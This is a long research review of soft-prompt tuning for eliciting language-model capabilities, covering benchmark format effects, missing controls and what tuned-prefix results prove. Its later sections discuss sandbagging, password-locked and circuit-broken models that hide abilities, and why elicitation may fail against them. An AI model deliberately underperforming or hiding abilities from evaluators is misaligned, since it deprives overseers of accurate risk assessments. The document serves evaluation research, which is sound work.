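A capable model might conceal an ability from an evaluator who can only type prompts and read the answers. But Nordby argues that a differentiable model "cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts". Gradient descent trained the model, so gradients must be able to pass through it, and soft-prompt tuning uses the same gradients.

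The argument shows that the optimiser gets a signal from inside the model, but not that the signal leads to a good prompt. Prompt tuning can change only a few inputs and has to work through frozen layers, whereas pretraining could adjust every weight. Gradient descent missed good prompts that Hsu and Lai had already calculated for some of their random networks.

The evaluator also has to give the optimiser examples of the behaviour or a score for it, so soft prompt tuning can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test. Nordby concedes in a footnote that if a model could somehow keep sandbagging despite training, soft prompts tuned in the same way might fail too.

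Training was often unstable in his own experiments. With 64 soft tokens, the 70m model did worse on a five-token string (0.32) than on a nine-token one (0.005), which he attributes to this instability. In pathfinding, the 410m model did better with 16 soft tokens (0.544) than with 64 (0.588). Longer prompts can take longer to train, and the loss curves for most of the larger models were still falling when he stopped training.

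Nordby ran everything on one graphics card and tuned for 512 to 4,096 steps, while Lester and colleagues used 30,000. His learning rate was 0.001, against their 0.3, which Lester and Constant describe as important for good results. The rates may not be directly comparable if the optimisers differ, but Nordby says he could not explore such settings properly. He also warns that a long prompt works only if the model can attend accurately to all of it, and that differences between datasets can be mistaken for differences in ability.

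A measured token count is an upper limit on the true distance to a behaviour, because better tuning might reach the same loss with fewer tokens. A high count is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is hard to reach.

### The missing control

Nordby did not run a random-network control. An untrained copy of Pythia might well learn to repeat a single token. In chess, it might learn which letters and digits are common. That would account for some of the fall in loss but have nothing to do with the language model's abilities.

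The closest thing to such a control comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove information from a trained model. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about invented authors from the TOFU dataset. They compared models that had never seen the facts, models fine-tuned on them, and models made to "forget" them using seven methods. For each question, they added soft tokens and tuned them to make the model produce the expected answer. If 3,000 steps were not enough, they doubled the number of tokens, up to 16.

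| Version of the model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then made to forget | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences were statistically significant. The counts had standard deviations of more than 3 tokens, so the test could have missed a small difference. But it should have detected a difference if learning the facts had made them much easier to elicit. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 tuning steps, one or two tokens were enough for every answer, which confirms that the count depends on how long the prompt is tuned.

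They also tuned prompts to produce random strings, which no model could have learned. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper on attacks against reasoning models, similarly found that the success rate approached 100% with only a few unrestricted soft tokens. Its experiments therefore also used vectors capped at the average length of a normal embedding.

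Chen and colleagues tuned a separate prompt for each answer, so the prompt could contain the answer itself. Nordby's repetition task has the same weakness. His chess and pathfinding prompts have to work on new games and grids, so storing answers helps much less, but a prompt can still store general patterns such as the format.

Measures that count bits or trained weights may avoid some of these problems. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a curve similar to Nordby's, with trained weights in place of tokens, and a logistic function fits it across several model families. Nobody seems to have tested token counts on models with and without prior knowledge of a task, as *Bits That Count* does for bits. One could teach chess to one copy of a Pythia model and not to another, then check whether the first needs far fewer soft tokens to reach the same loss.

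### A contest between weight tuning and soft prompts

Nordby has proposed a different test, in which one side tunes a model's weights to make a behaviour appear only on certain inputs, and the other side tries to elicit it with soft prompts. He says that if the weight tuners could create behaviour that no soft prompt elicits, this would seriously undermine the use of soft prompts in evaluating dangerous abilities. Evaluators could trust soft prompts more if large sets of well-tuned ones always succeeded. He would also like to know whether weight tuning can block the effects of soft prompts without damaging the model's useful abilities.

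*The Elicitation Game* describes a similar contest, using language models trained to show certain abilities only when given a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to elicit these abilities without the password. Giving the model a few examples or writing the beginning of its answer worked fairly well, but steering its activations did not.

A contest with soft prompts would also need a copy of the model without the hidden behaviour. Suppose one side tunes the weights to hide a 100-character secret, and the other tunes a soft token until the model prints it. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the same tuning would make the unmodified copy print the secret too. To win, the side tuning soft prompts would have to elicit the behaviour from the altered model with fewer tokens or less tuning than the copy needs, or without access to the hidden answers.

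## Ten tuned vectors on standard benchmarks: separating knowledge from answer format

Nordby added soft tokens until they stopped helping. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, fixed the number at ten and stopped tuning after about 80 steps. They wanted the prompt to teach a model the benchmark's answer format without teaching it anything about the subject. If that works, the tuned score reflects the knowledge the model had before tuning.

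### A correct answer that scores zero

Erkan illustrates the problem in a blog post for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, with a question from GSM8K. Mimi picks up two dozen seashells, Kyle finds twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. How many does Leigh have? A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, correctly works out 24, 48 and then 16. But the answer must be in the form "#### 16", and the model never writes that. Instead it repeats the question, answers 8, repeats the question again, and scores zero.

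Base models are especially prone to this because developers usually teach answer formats in post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. But post-trained models have similar trouble. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 84.5% to 91.0% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format.

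Base models don't always do worse, either. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models* (2026), they consistently beat their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step without examples. The largest drop from base to instruction-tuned model was 32.67%, for Llama3-70B. The size and even the direction of the gap therefore depend on how the test is set up.

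### The tuning and the two measures

Erkan and colleagues tuned the ten vectors on the benchmark's training split, then used the same vectors on the test split. The 80 steps used about 640 examples, or eight per step. In a model with 7 billion weights and vectors of length 4,096, the ten vectors contain about 41,000 numbers, which is 0.0006% of the number of weights. Tuning takes about a minute and a half.

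They scored knowledge and format separately, on seven models and seven datasets:

| | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge accuracy | the model gives the correct option the highest log-likelihood | a judge model finds the correct answer anywhere in the response |
| Format-following accuracy | the generated text exactly matches one of the options | the judge finds that the response has the expected format |

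The judge was Qwen3-32B, another language model, and the team designed its instructions using human-checked examples. A model that writes "It is Berlin" where the benchmark requires "#### Berlin" gets credit for knowledge but not for format, whereas an ordinary benchmark score requires both.

During tuning, format-following rose to 90–100% while knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Multiple-choice tasks levelled off after about 40 steps, since the model only has to copy an option with its letter, as in "A. Berlin". Open tasks took about 80 steps because they have more demanding formats, such as GSM8K's "####", short phrases for trivia, or LaTeX for mathematics.

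The tuned prompts did significantly better than both zero-shot prompts, which contained only the base prompt and the question, and few-shot prompts, which added three solved examples. Post-trained models could also benefit from tuning. The gap between base models and their post-trained versions was smallest with tuned prompts.

### Predicting the ranking after post-training

A developer may pretrain many candidate models on different mixtures of data and want to know which will be best after post-training. Post-training them all would be very expensive, so Erkan and colleagues tested whether the base models' tuned scores could predict their ranking after post-training. They counted the swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. For example, going from A, B, C, D to B, A, D, C takes two swaps. With seven models, the maximum is 21 swaps, and two unrelated rankings differ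 by 10.5 on average.

The tuned scores predicted the final ranking more reliably than zero-shot and few-shot scores. Erkan shows one untuned ranking about 11 swaps away from the final one, which is no better than chance if it includes all seven models. Many of the untuned scores were close to zero, and the sorting program put tied models in alphabetical order, so any agreement between such a ranking and the final one may have little to do with the models.

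This makes the untuned scores an easy baseline to beat. The knowledge accuracy of the untuned models would be a harder one. If tuning does leave knowledge accuracy unchanged, ranking the models by it should give nearly the same order before and after tuning.

A good prediction also wouldn't show that the prompt taught nothing. Post-training teaches too, so a score that partly reflected how quickly each model learns the task might predict the final ranking just as well or better. A developer choosing between candidates may not care whether the score reflects prior knowledge or learning speed, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know what a base model already knew.

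### Whether ten vectors are too few to teach

Erkan argues that ten vectors and 80 steps are just enough for a model to learn the format but not to gain new knowledge about the task. The limit on vectors does little to prevent the model from gaining that knowledge. The answers to 640 four-option questions contain at most 1,280 bits of information, and Kuratov and colleagues found that one tuned vector could supply about 2,100 bits to Llama-3.2-1B. With 16 vectors, the same model reproduced a text of 7,168 tokens.

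However, a vector can store a text without making the model able to use it. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) lengthened the stored text one token at a time, continuing only while the model could reproduce all of it without help. One vector held about 1,438 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. Putting such a vector before other tasks moderately reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even with the original text also in the input. Performance collapsed almost completely on tasks where the model had to write its own answer.

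Tarasov and colleagues conclude that a vector can make a model recite a text without encoding the text in a form the model can use flexibly. But they tuned their vectors only for recitation. A prompt tuned on hundreds of different questions has to work with all of them, so it may convey something more general.

The limit of 640 examples is a better safeguard. Genewein and colleagues tuned their coin-flip prefixes on 400 times as many sequences, and memorising 640 answers would not help much with new questions. But a few hundred examples can still teach simple patterns, such as the common answers that the untrained BERT learned.

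A limit on steps also means little without the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the vectors. Erkan and colleagues chose 80 steps because by then format-following had levelled off and knowledge had not increased. That is a sensible way to choose, but the number comes from these models and datasets. On a new benchmark, an evaluator would have to plot format-following and knowledge against steps again.

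### What a flat knowledge curve can hide

The flat curve is the best evidence that the prompts mostly taught format. It is most convincing for multiple-choice questions scored by comparing the likelihoods of the options, because the model doesn't have to write anything. A base model that can't follow the answer format can still get full credit for what it knows before tuning. If the prompt taught it useful facts or common answers, its score should rise.

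Average accuracy can stay flat while individual answers change. If a prompt taught a model five answers in a hundred and made it lose five others, the curve would not move. Separate counts of the questions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong would reveal this.

Another problem with open-ended questions is that the judge gives credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response. In the seashell example, the base model gave both 16 and 8. A model that keeps writing has several chances to produce the right number, and tuning removes most of those chances by making it stop after one answer.

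Suppose an untuned model's first answer is right on 50 questions out of 100, and its rambling contains the right answer to another 10. The judge gives it 60. After tuning, the model gives a single answer to each question and gets 60 right. Knowledge accuracy stays at 60, although the model's first answers have improved by 10 points. The judge would detect this improvement only if it marked just the first complete answer, both before and after tuning.

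Knowledge accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head*, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.5% on open questions but 62.5% on multiple choice, and the 70B version scored 90.0% and 68.5%. The larger model did better only on multiple choice. Part of the difference may come from answer format, since the test accepted only the exact next token.

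Using a flat curve to justify the method is also somewhat odd. The stronger the evidence that tuning adds no knowledge, the less an evaluator needs tuning to measure knowledge, because the untuned model would get the same knowledge score. Erkan accepts that comparing likelihoods works well for multiple choice, but argues that free-form responses are hard to mark reliably when they contain extra reasoning or several answers. Tuning makes the responses uniform enough for an ordinary scoring program to mark, which is a practical advantage but a more modest one than revealing hidden knowledge.

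### Changes in how a model solves a problem

A prompt can also change how a model works through a problem, which is neither format nor factual knowledge. The correctly formatted solution in Erkan's seashell example includes "<<2*12=24>>", a calculator note of the kind found throughout GSM8K's training solutions. The tuning examples evidently convey a style of working as well as the final line. Writing out the steps often helps a language model with arithmetic, so this style could improve its answers without teaching it any mathematics.

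*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes tuning a soft prompt so that a frozen model would imitate a teacher model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. On 200 of the teacher's solutions, the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions. The frozen model tended to write "Thus" after a result and move on, but with the prompt it more often wrote "But" or "Check" and examined the result first.

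The prompt had already closed 78% of the gap by update 40, so a limit of 80 steps would not necessarily prevent such a change. The comparison is rough, because one of those updates may use far more data than a step in Erkan and colleagues' method. Checking may also be something the model could already do but rarely did. In that case the prompt elicits an existing ability, but the gain still comes from more than removing a formatting penalty.

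Inspecting the vectors would not reveal what kind of change the tuning made. In the soft prompts of six models, 84–100% of the vectors were still closer to their starting word than to any other word in the vocabulary, although in five of the models most had moved far from it.

### Training every model before the test

Some researchers deal with unfamiliar formats by training every model on the task before comparing them, but the results can depend on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 worked examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They tuned the model's weights on long solutions, so ten tuned vectors may be less sensitive to the choice of data, but the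 result shows that a thousand examples can affect far more than the format.

Wang and Heckel's method needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's questions, rewarding answers that match the model's most common answer. Before this training, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored about 27 points higher than the base model on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept a consistent lead.

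They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The extra training may instead have taught the base model what the other versions had already learned. Their check on held-out questions rules out simple overfitting, but not this possibility. Erkan and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because it does not change the weights and tracks knowledge throughout the tuning.

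### Controls for a short soft prompt

Erkan describes zero-shot and few-shot prompts as baselines, but not an untrained network. The same tuning on an untrained copy would probably give knowledge accuracy near chance, about 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on GSM8K. The copy might still do well on format in some tasks. If the options were always "yes" and "no", it could follow the format perfectly by always answering "yes". If the options changed with each question, following the format would be much harder, because the network would have to find an option in the input and copy it. As with BERT, this untrained control would not show how much a trained model can learn from the same examples.

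Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used a different control, placing untrained vectors in front of a trained model. They tuned 32 vectors to make language models rate chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalisation as human annotators had. The tuned vectors beat random ones in nearly all conditions, but random vectors sometimes improved the worst models, perhaps just by disturbing a model that kept giving the same few scores. A looping base model might benefit in the same way, so it is worth testing random vectors before crediting the tuning.

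Some of the poor ratings came from a misunderstanding of the task. Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity scores had an agreement of −0.539 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Reversing the model's scores raised the agreement to 0.391, so it could partly recognise toxicity but had applied the rating scale in reverse. Correcting the direction of the scale is close to what Erkan and colleagues mean by format.

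The tuned vectors could evidently also specify much of the task in place of written instructions. Janusko and colleagues removed the rating criteria from the prompt and tuned new vectors. Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with the annotators rose slightly, though the researchers also changed how they read off its scores. Llama's agreement on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. Janusko and colleagues could not tell whether tuning had added information about the task or reorganised what the models already represented. They used 9,615 examples three times each, about 45 times Erkan and colleagues' training budget.

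A more direct test of the short budget would be to tune on answers that have the right format but belong to other questions. A prompt that learns only the format should do about as well on the test questions as one tuned on correct answers. An equally good score would be strong evidence that the correctness of the training answers had contributed nothing. A lower score would be ambiguous, because tuning on wrong answers might itself make the model less accurate.

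## What a tuned-prefix result lets an evaluator conclude

After tuning a prefix, an evaluator has a score and wants to turn it into a statement about the model. People commonly draw one of these inferences:

1. A model's default behaviour understates what someone could make it do, so evaluations must elicit.
2. A model that succeeds under a tuned prefix already had the ability.
3. A model that fails under a tuned prefix lacks the ability.

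The case for eliciting is strong. The other two inferences depend on premises that are false for some networks, though extra controls can often make them reasonable.

### Default behaviour as a minimum

The argument for eliciting goes like this:

- A model's answers depend on the form of the input as well as on its weights.
- An ordinary test uses only one form.
- The people whose use of the model matters can choose other forms.
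- So they may get better results than the ordinary test does.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first premise. It tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions that were reworded without changing their meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points. But for up to 23% of questions, whether a model got the original wording right differed from its most common result across all the wordings. Models that got the original wrong often answered at least one other version correctly.

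Faghih and colleagues treat accuracy on the best wording of each question as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. But this accuracy also counts lucky guesses. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of five wordings, and the guesses are independent, it will get at least one right 41% of the time without knowing anything. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score has a similar problem. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and score it on another.

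An evaluator can ask what a particular kind of person could get a model to do, given their skill, budget and access. If the evaluator instead asks what the model could do under any conditions, a developer might fairly object that elicitation can always be taken further, so the result reflects the effort more than the model.

Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The team could not represent everyone who works on open-source models, whose methods keep improving. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, but this helps only while the developer controls the weights and can still react.

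Elicitation is also unnecessary when the default score is enough to establish the capability. If a model gives dangerous help in response to an ordinary question, a higher score would not change the conclusion that it can do so.

### From success under a prefix to an ability

The second inference, which also looks simple, is that the weights must already have contained the ability. The network performs the task with the tuned prefix in place, tuning the prefix doesn't change the weights, and a network can do only what its weights allow.

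However, a network's weights can make an ability possible with a tuned prefix without containing much of that ability. The untrained Transformer that predicts coin flips meets every premise, and so does Hsu and Lai's random attention layer. If these networks had the abilities before tuning, so did nearly every sufficiently large network of the right type, and an evaluator learns almost nothing about a particular model from finding that it had them too.

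A better defence is to say what having a capability requires, and then check whether a tuned prefix can demonstrate it.

### What it means to have a capability

On the broadest definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds at a task under some set of conditions. This definition is too broad, since the conditions could include a list of the answers.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines capability more narrowly. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would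 not.

A tuned prefix can resemble either a request or a dictionary. The prefix that makes a pretrained coin predictor expect a bias of 0.2 is like a request, because the predictor already handles coins of every bias. Hsu and Lai's calculated prompt is a dictionary, with one entry per vector. The prefix for the untrained Transformer falls in between, because it is far too small to list the right prediction for every sequence but was fitted to 256,000 examples. An evaluator cannot settle such cases by applying the word "reasonable" or by reading the vectors, but can at least grade them using Donoway and colleagues' count of the information gained in tuning.

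Another approach is philosophers' conditional analysis of ability, which says that someone can do something when they would succeed if they tried. It is unclear what trying would mean for a network, but an evaluator can use a behavioural criterion instead. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes.

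The untrained BERT clearly fails this test. With a tuned prompt, it answers "Antarctica" whatever place the question is about, so its 72% on continents does not count as an attempt to identify them. The untrained coin predictor passes, because its regret could not come close to the optimum unless its predictions depended on the flips. The test can therefore detect a constant answer, but it cannot show whether a procedure that does respond to the input came from the weights or the prefix.

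What a tuned-prefix result shows depends partly on whether the prefix counts as part of the model. If the prefix belongs to the test conditions, like the wording of a question, the untrained Transformer had the ability, but if it is a new component, only the combined system has it. Evaluators commonly treat a model with tuned weights as a new model. Its success is indirect evidence about the original model, and that evidence is stronger when little tuning was needed. There seems to be little reason to treat a prefix tuned on the same data differently just because its values are supplied at the input.

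If a tuned prefix succeeds after a few steps on a few examples, that is evidence that the network already had the ability, provided that a network without it could not have learned the task with as little tuning. Success after long tuning is much weaker evidence.

### When the concern is what someone could obtain cheaply

An evaluator worried about misuse may not care whether tuning recovered knowledge or taught it. If someone with the weights can tune ten vectors in two minutes and get working instructions for an attack, the harm is the same either way. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers what people could exploit through ordinary access, but leaves out abilities that users with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. For a model whose weights anyone can download, those abilities are a large part of the risk.

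The source of an ability does not affect how much harm the tuned model can do, but it matters for other questions, including how much of that harm a particular release would add. Suppose a tuned prefix brings a new model to 70% on a dangerous task, while the same tuning brings an already public model to 68%. The danger is real, but releasing the new model adds only two points. If an untrained network also reached 68%, attackers would not need a trained model at all. For release decisions, the best public model is therefore a more useful baseline than an untrained one.

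Whether the ability comes from the model or from tuning also affects what an attacker needs. If the model already has the ability, a handful of examples may be enough. If tuning has to teach the task, the attacker must find enough examples with correct answers, and for dangerous tasks those may be harder to get than the model's weights. In that case, an evaluator who tunes on examples written by experts could greatly overestimate what an attacker without such examples could do.

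Some evaluations concern what a model might do without an attacker. Redwood Research uses the term "generalization-bounding elicitation" for estimating how dangerously a model could behave if something in its ordinary inputs unlocked an ability it had not shown in testing. For this estimate, the evaluator needs to know whether an ability seen with a tuned prefix came from the weights or from the prefix, because an unusual input might unlock an ability in the weights, while one that the prefix supplied is absent without that prefix.

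### Tuning on one task and testing on another

An evaluator can test whether tuning taught the model an ability or brought out one it already had by using tasks that the tuning data did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models that had a hidden ability. They tuned the weights on 512 good answers from one area of mathematics, and the models recovered their performance in other areas too. Gains also carried over between programming and mathematics, but results on exam questions varied by subject. Programs contain few solutions to maths problems, so it is hard to explain the gain in mathematics by what the models learned from the programming examples.

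They also tuned the models on answers from the weak model, which the models had been trained to imitate to hide their skill. This slightly raised accuracy on two of the four main tasks. Poor answers are unlikely to teach new skill, so the tuning probably disrupted the hiding.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) elicited knowledge without any tuning in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They gave models an incentive to answer exam questions wrongly. They then compared the activity of the attention heads under honest and dishonest instructions, and looked for heads whose activity had become less coordinated with that of related heads. Switching off some of these heads raised Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off randomly chosen heads gave 22.4%. Removing part of a network's computation cannot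 add facts, so this gain is much better evidence of existing knowledge than the same gain from a tuned prefix would be.

An evaluator could apply the first of these tests to soft prompts by tuning on some subjects and scoring on others. Zhong and colleagues tuned BERT's prompts separately for each relation, and Erkan and colleagues used the training questions of the same benchmark, so neither result provides this evidence.

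Redwood Research points out that tuning a model on tasks unrelated to the test teaches it less about the test, but may also leave it hiding its ability there. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, tunes on five and tests on the other five. A model that deliberately underperforms only on collusion, meaning secret cooperation with other AI systems, will keep doing so if collusion is among the test tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that tuning on a kind of task where the model had never hidden anything did little to recover its hidden abilities.

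### From failure under a prefix to the absence of an ability

The third inference is that the model lacks an ability if tuning fails to find a prefix that brings it out. This inference is valid only if a model with the ability would have such a prefix at the chosen length and tuning would find it.

A good prefix may not exist. In partly trained language models, for example, the right answer can be recoverable from the internal vectors before the output layer can express it, and a prefix cannot replace that layer. Even when a good prefix exists, gradient descent may not find it, as happened with some of Hsu and Lai's random networks.

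Redwood Research adds several reasons why tuning of any kind may fail on an advanced model:

- Human examples may teach a method that suits humans better than the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so imitating the experts might make them worse.
- A model that underperforms only rarely has almost the same average loss as one that never does, which leaves gradient descent little to correct.
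- Some abilities may develop while a model works on a long task, and training on short examples may never reach them.
- In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the strategies that would succeed, so the training would never reward them.

Most of these concern the training signal or the examples, and soft prompt tuning depends on both just as weight tuning does.

Someone defending the third inference could reply that these are only possibilities, and that tuning is powerful and usually works. Researchers can test that claim on models with a known hidden ability.

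### Which methods recover a known hidden ability

In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers train a model to answer well only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the good answers without it.

Using weight tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good example to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. For multiple-choice exam questions, they needed a few hundred examples. They suggest that a long answer provides more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

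The quality of the examples also mattered. Models tuned on examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than it did but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used examples from an earlier Claude.

Without good examples, training the locked models on their own successful attempts recovered most of their programming ability. This worked much less well on competition mathematics when the locked models' visible behaviour imitated a very weak model, because they then almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

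Niyigaba and colleagues got a less reassuring result with tuning. They used two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version of the language model Mistral. In the kind they call "circuit-broken", extra training also makes the internal activations differ when the password is missing. These are the models' accuracies without the password:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
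|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Tuning only the selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked base model, five examples in the prompt recovered far more accuracy than either standard form of weight tuning. An evaluator who relied on tuning all the weights would have seen 28.2% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and might have concluded that the model did not know the subject. On the circuit-broken base model, the order reversed, with tuning all the weights reaching 58.4% and five examples leaving the model near chance.

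The amount of tuning data probably explains much of the disagreement with Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues used four examples for each tuning method in their main comparison, which tested models with an incentive to fail. Four answers to four-option questions carry at most eight bits of information, and a large model can memorise them without changing how it answers anything else. If the locked models also got only a few examples, we would expect results well short of full recovery, based on Greenblatt and colleagues' exam experiments. *The Elicitation Game*, which found fine-tuning to be the best method overall, may also have used a different amount of tuning data.

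It also matters how a model's ability was hidden. A model password-locked on bare questions may still answer well when the prompt takes a different form, such as one with five solved examples. For their exam task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to answer badly even after a correct example, which should make such prompts less effective. They warn that their models are a poor test of prompting methods in general, because they made no special effort to make the models resistant to them.

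Models given the same instruction to fail responded to different methods. On one set of exam questions, five examples lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24.3% to 15.6%, while tuning all the weights raised it to 68.1%. Qwen3-32B reached 73.0% with the examples and 63.6% with tuning. An evaluator therefore could not safely conclude from any one method that an ability was absent.

These experiments are a limited guide to natural failures, because researchers caused the underperformance deliberately in all of them. Underperformance that arises by itself in training could be harder to remove. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards. The comparisons also used text prompts and changes to the network, not soft prompts. Nordby has proposed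 a contest that would fill this gap, in which soft prompts would have to recover behaviour hidden by weight tuning.

### How much a success or failure should count

A success and a failure each have two possible explanations, and an untrained copy helps to tell them apart:

| Trained network | Untrained copy | What the pair of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The architecture and the tuning are enough for the task. The trained network's success is weak evidence about what its training taught. |
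| succeeds | fails | Training contributed something. It may be the ability itself, or only a better starting point for learning the task. |
| fails | succeeds | The task is within reach of the architecture. Either training made the network harder to redirect, or the tuning went wrong. |
| fails | fails | There is some evidence that the ability is absent, but a prefix may be the wrong tool for the task. |

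How strong the evidence is depends on two rates. Let s be the share of models with the ability that succeed under the tuned prefix, and t the share of models without it that succeed anyway. If the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it, Bayes' rule gives

probability of the ability after a success = s / (s + t)

probability of the ability after a failure = (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (1 − t))

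Here are some invented rates:

| Success with the ability (s) | Success without it (t) | Probability of the ability after a success | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

When tuning can teach the task to almost any model, as in the second row, a success barely changes the evaluator's estimate of whether the model already had the ability. In the third row, the method misses half of the real abilities, so a failure still leaves more than a one in three chance that the model has the ability.

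An evaluator can estimate s using models with a known hidden ability. An untrained copy gives a rough estimate of t, but it is usually too low, as with BERT and the manufacturers. A similar model whose training data left out the task would be a better control.

An evaluator could support a negative result by first showing that the same tuning recovers the ability from a locked version of a similar model. Redwood Research considers success on a few different kinds of locked model fairly strong evidence, especially when there is a theoretical reason to expect the tuning to work. It adds that a sandbagging model might break the usual pattern of doing better on easy problems than on hard ones, or fall suspiciously below the trend set by smaller models. These signs are less useful for unusual skills, where nobody knows what a normal pattern looks like.

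### What guidance and rules ask of elicitation

Official guidance mostly concerns scores that understate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute asks evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly asks evaluators in its example guidelines to measure everything a model could likely do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because people who pose a threat may fine-tune or otherwise modify it. In a companion report, METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for later improvements, including those made by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

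Developers who sign Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, are expected to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and their elicitation must match the abilities of likely misusers as well as the model's expected use. Possible measures include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computation when the model answers. The summary does not list soft prompts, though they would fall under fine-tuning in Redwood Research's classification.

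Developers may comply with the underlying law in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The law's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later.

Developers have adopted some of these methods. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations. The Future of Life Institute records flexible limits on answer length in tests of hacking ability, and scores based on five attempts in some tests of weapons knowledge. METR (2025) has drafted an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based on the European code. Its provisions include state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and reproducible results.

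Reproducibility matters for tuned prompts because "state-of-the-art elicitation" could mean ten vectors tuned for 80 steps or full weight tuning on thousands of expert solutions, and the scores would support different conclusions. The emphasis on avoiding low scores is sensible when the danger is releasing a harmful model. It offers less protection against crediting a model with an ability that the evaluator taught it during tuning. That mistake could lead a developer to withhold a harmless model or misjudge what the model's original training had produced.

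### Who can tune a soft prompt

The requirement to match likely misusers makes access important, because soft prompts need gradients:

| Person | Available methods | Relevance of a soft-prompt score |
|---|---|---|
| User limited to text | written prompts, worked examples, repeated attempts | may be out of reach |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | the above, plus weight tuning that the developer runs | indirect, since the method differs |
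| Anyone with the weights | soft prompts, LoRA, full weight tuning | directly achievable with similar data and skill |

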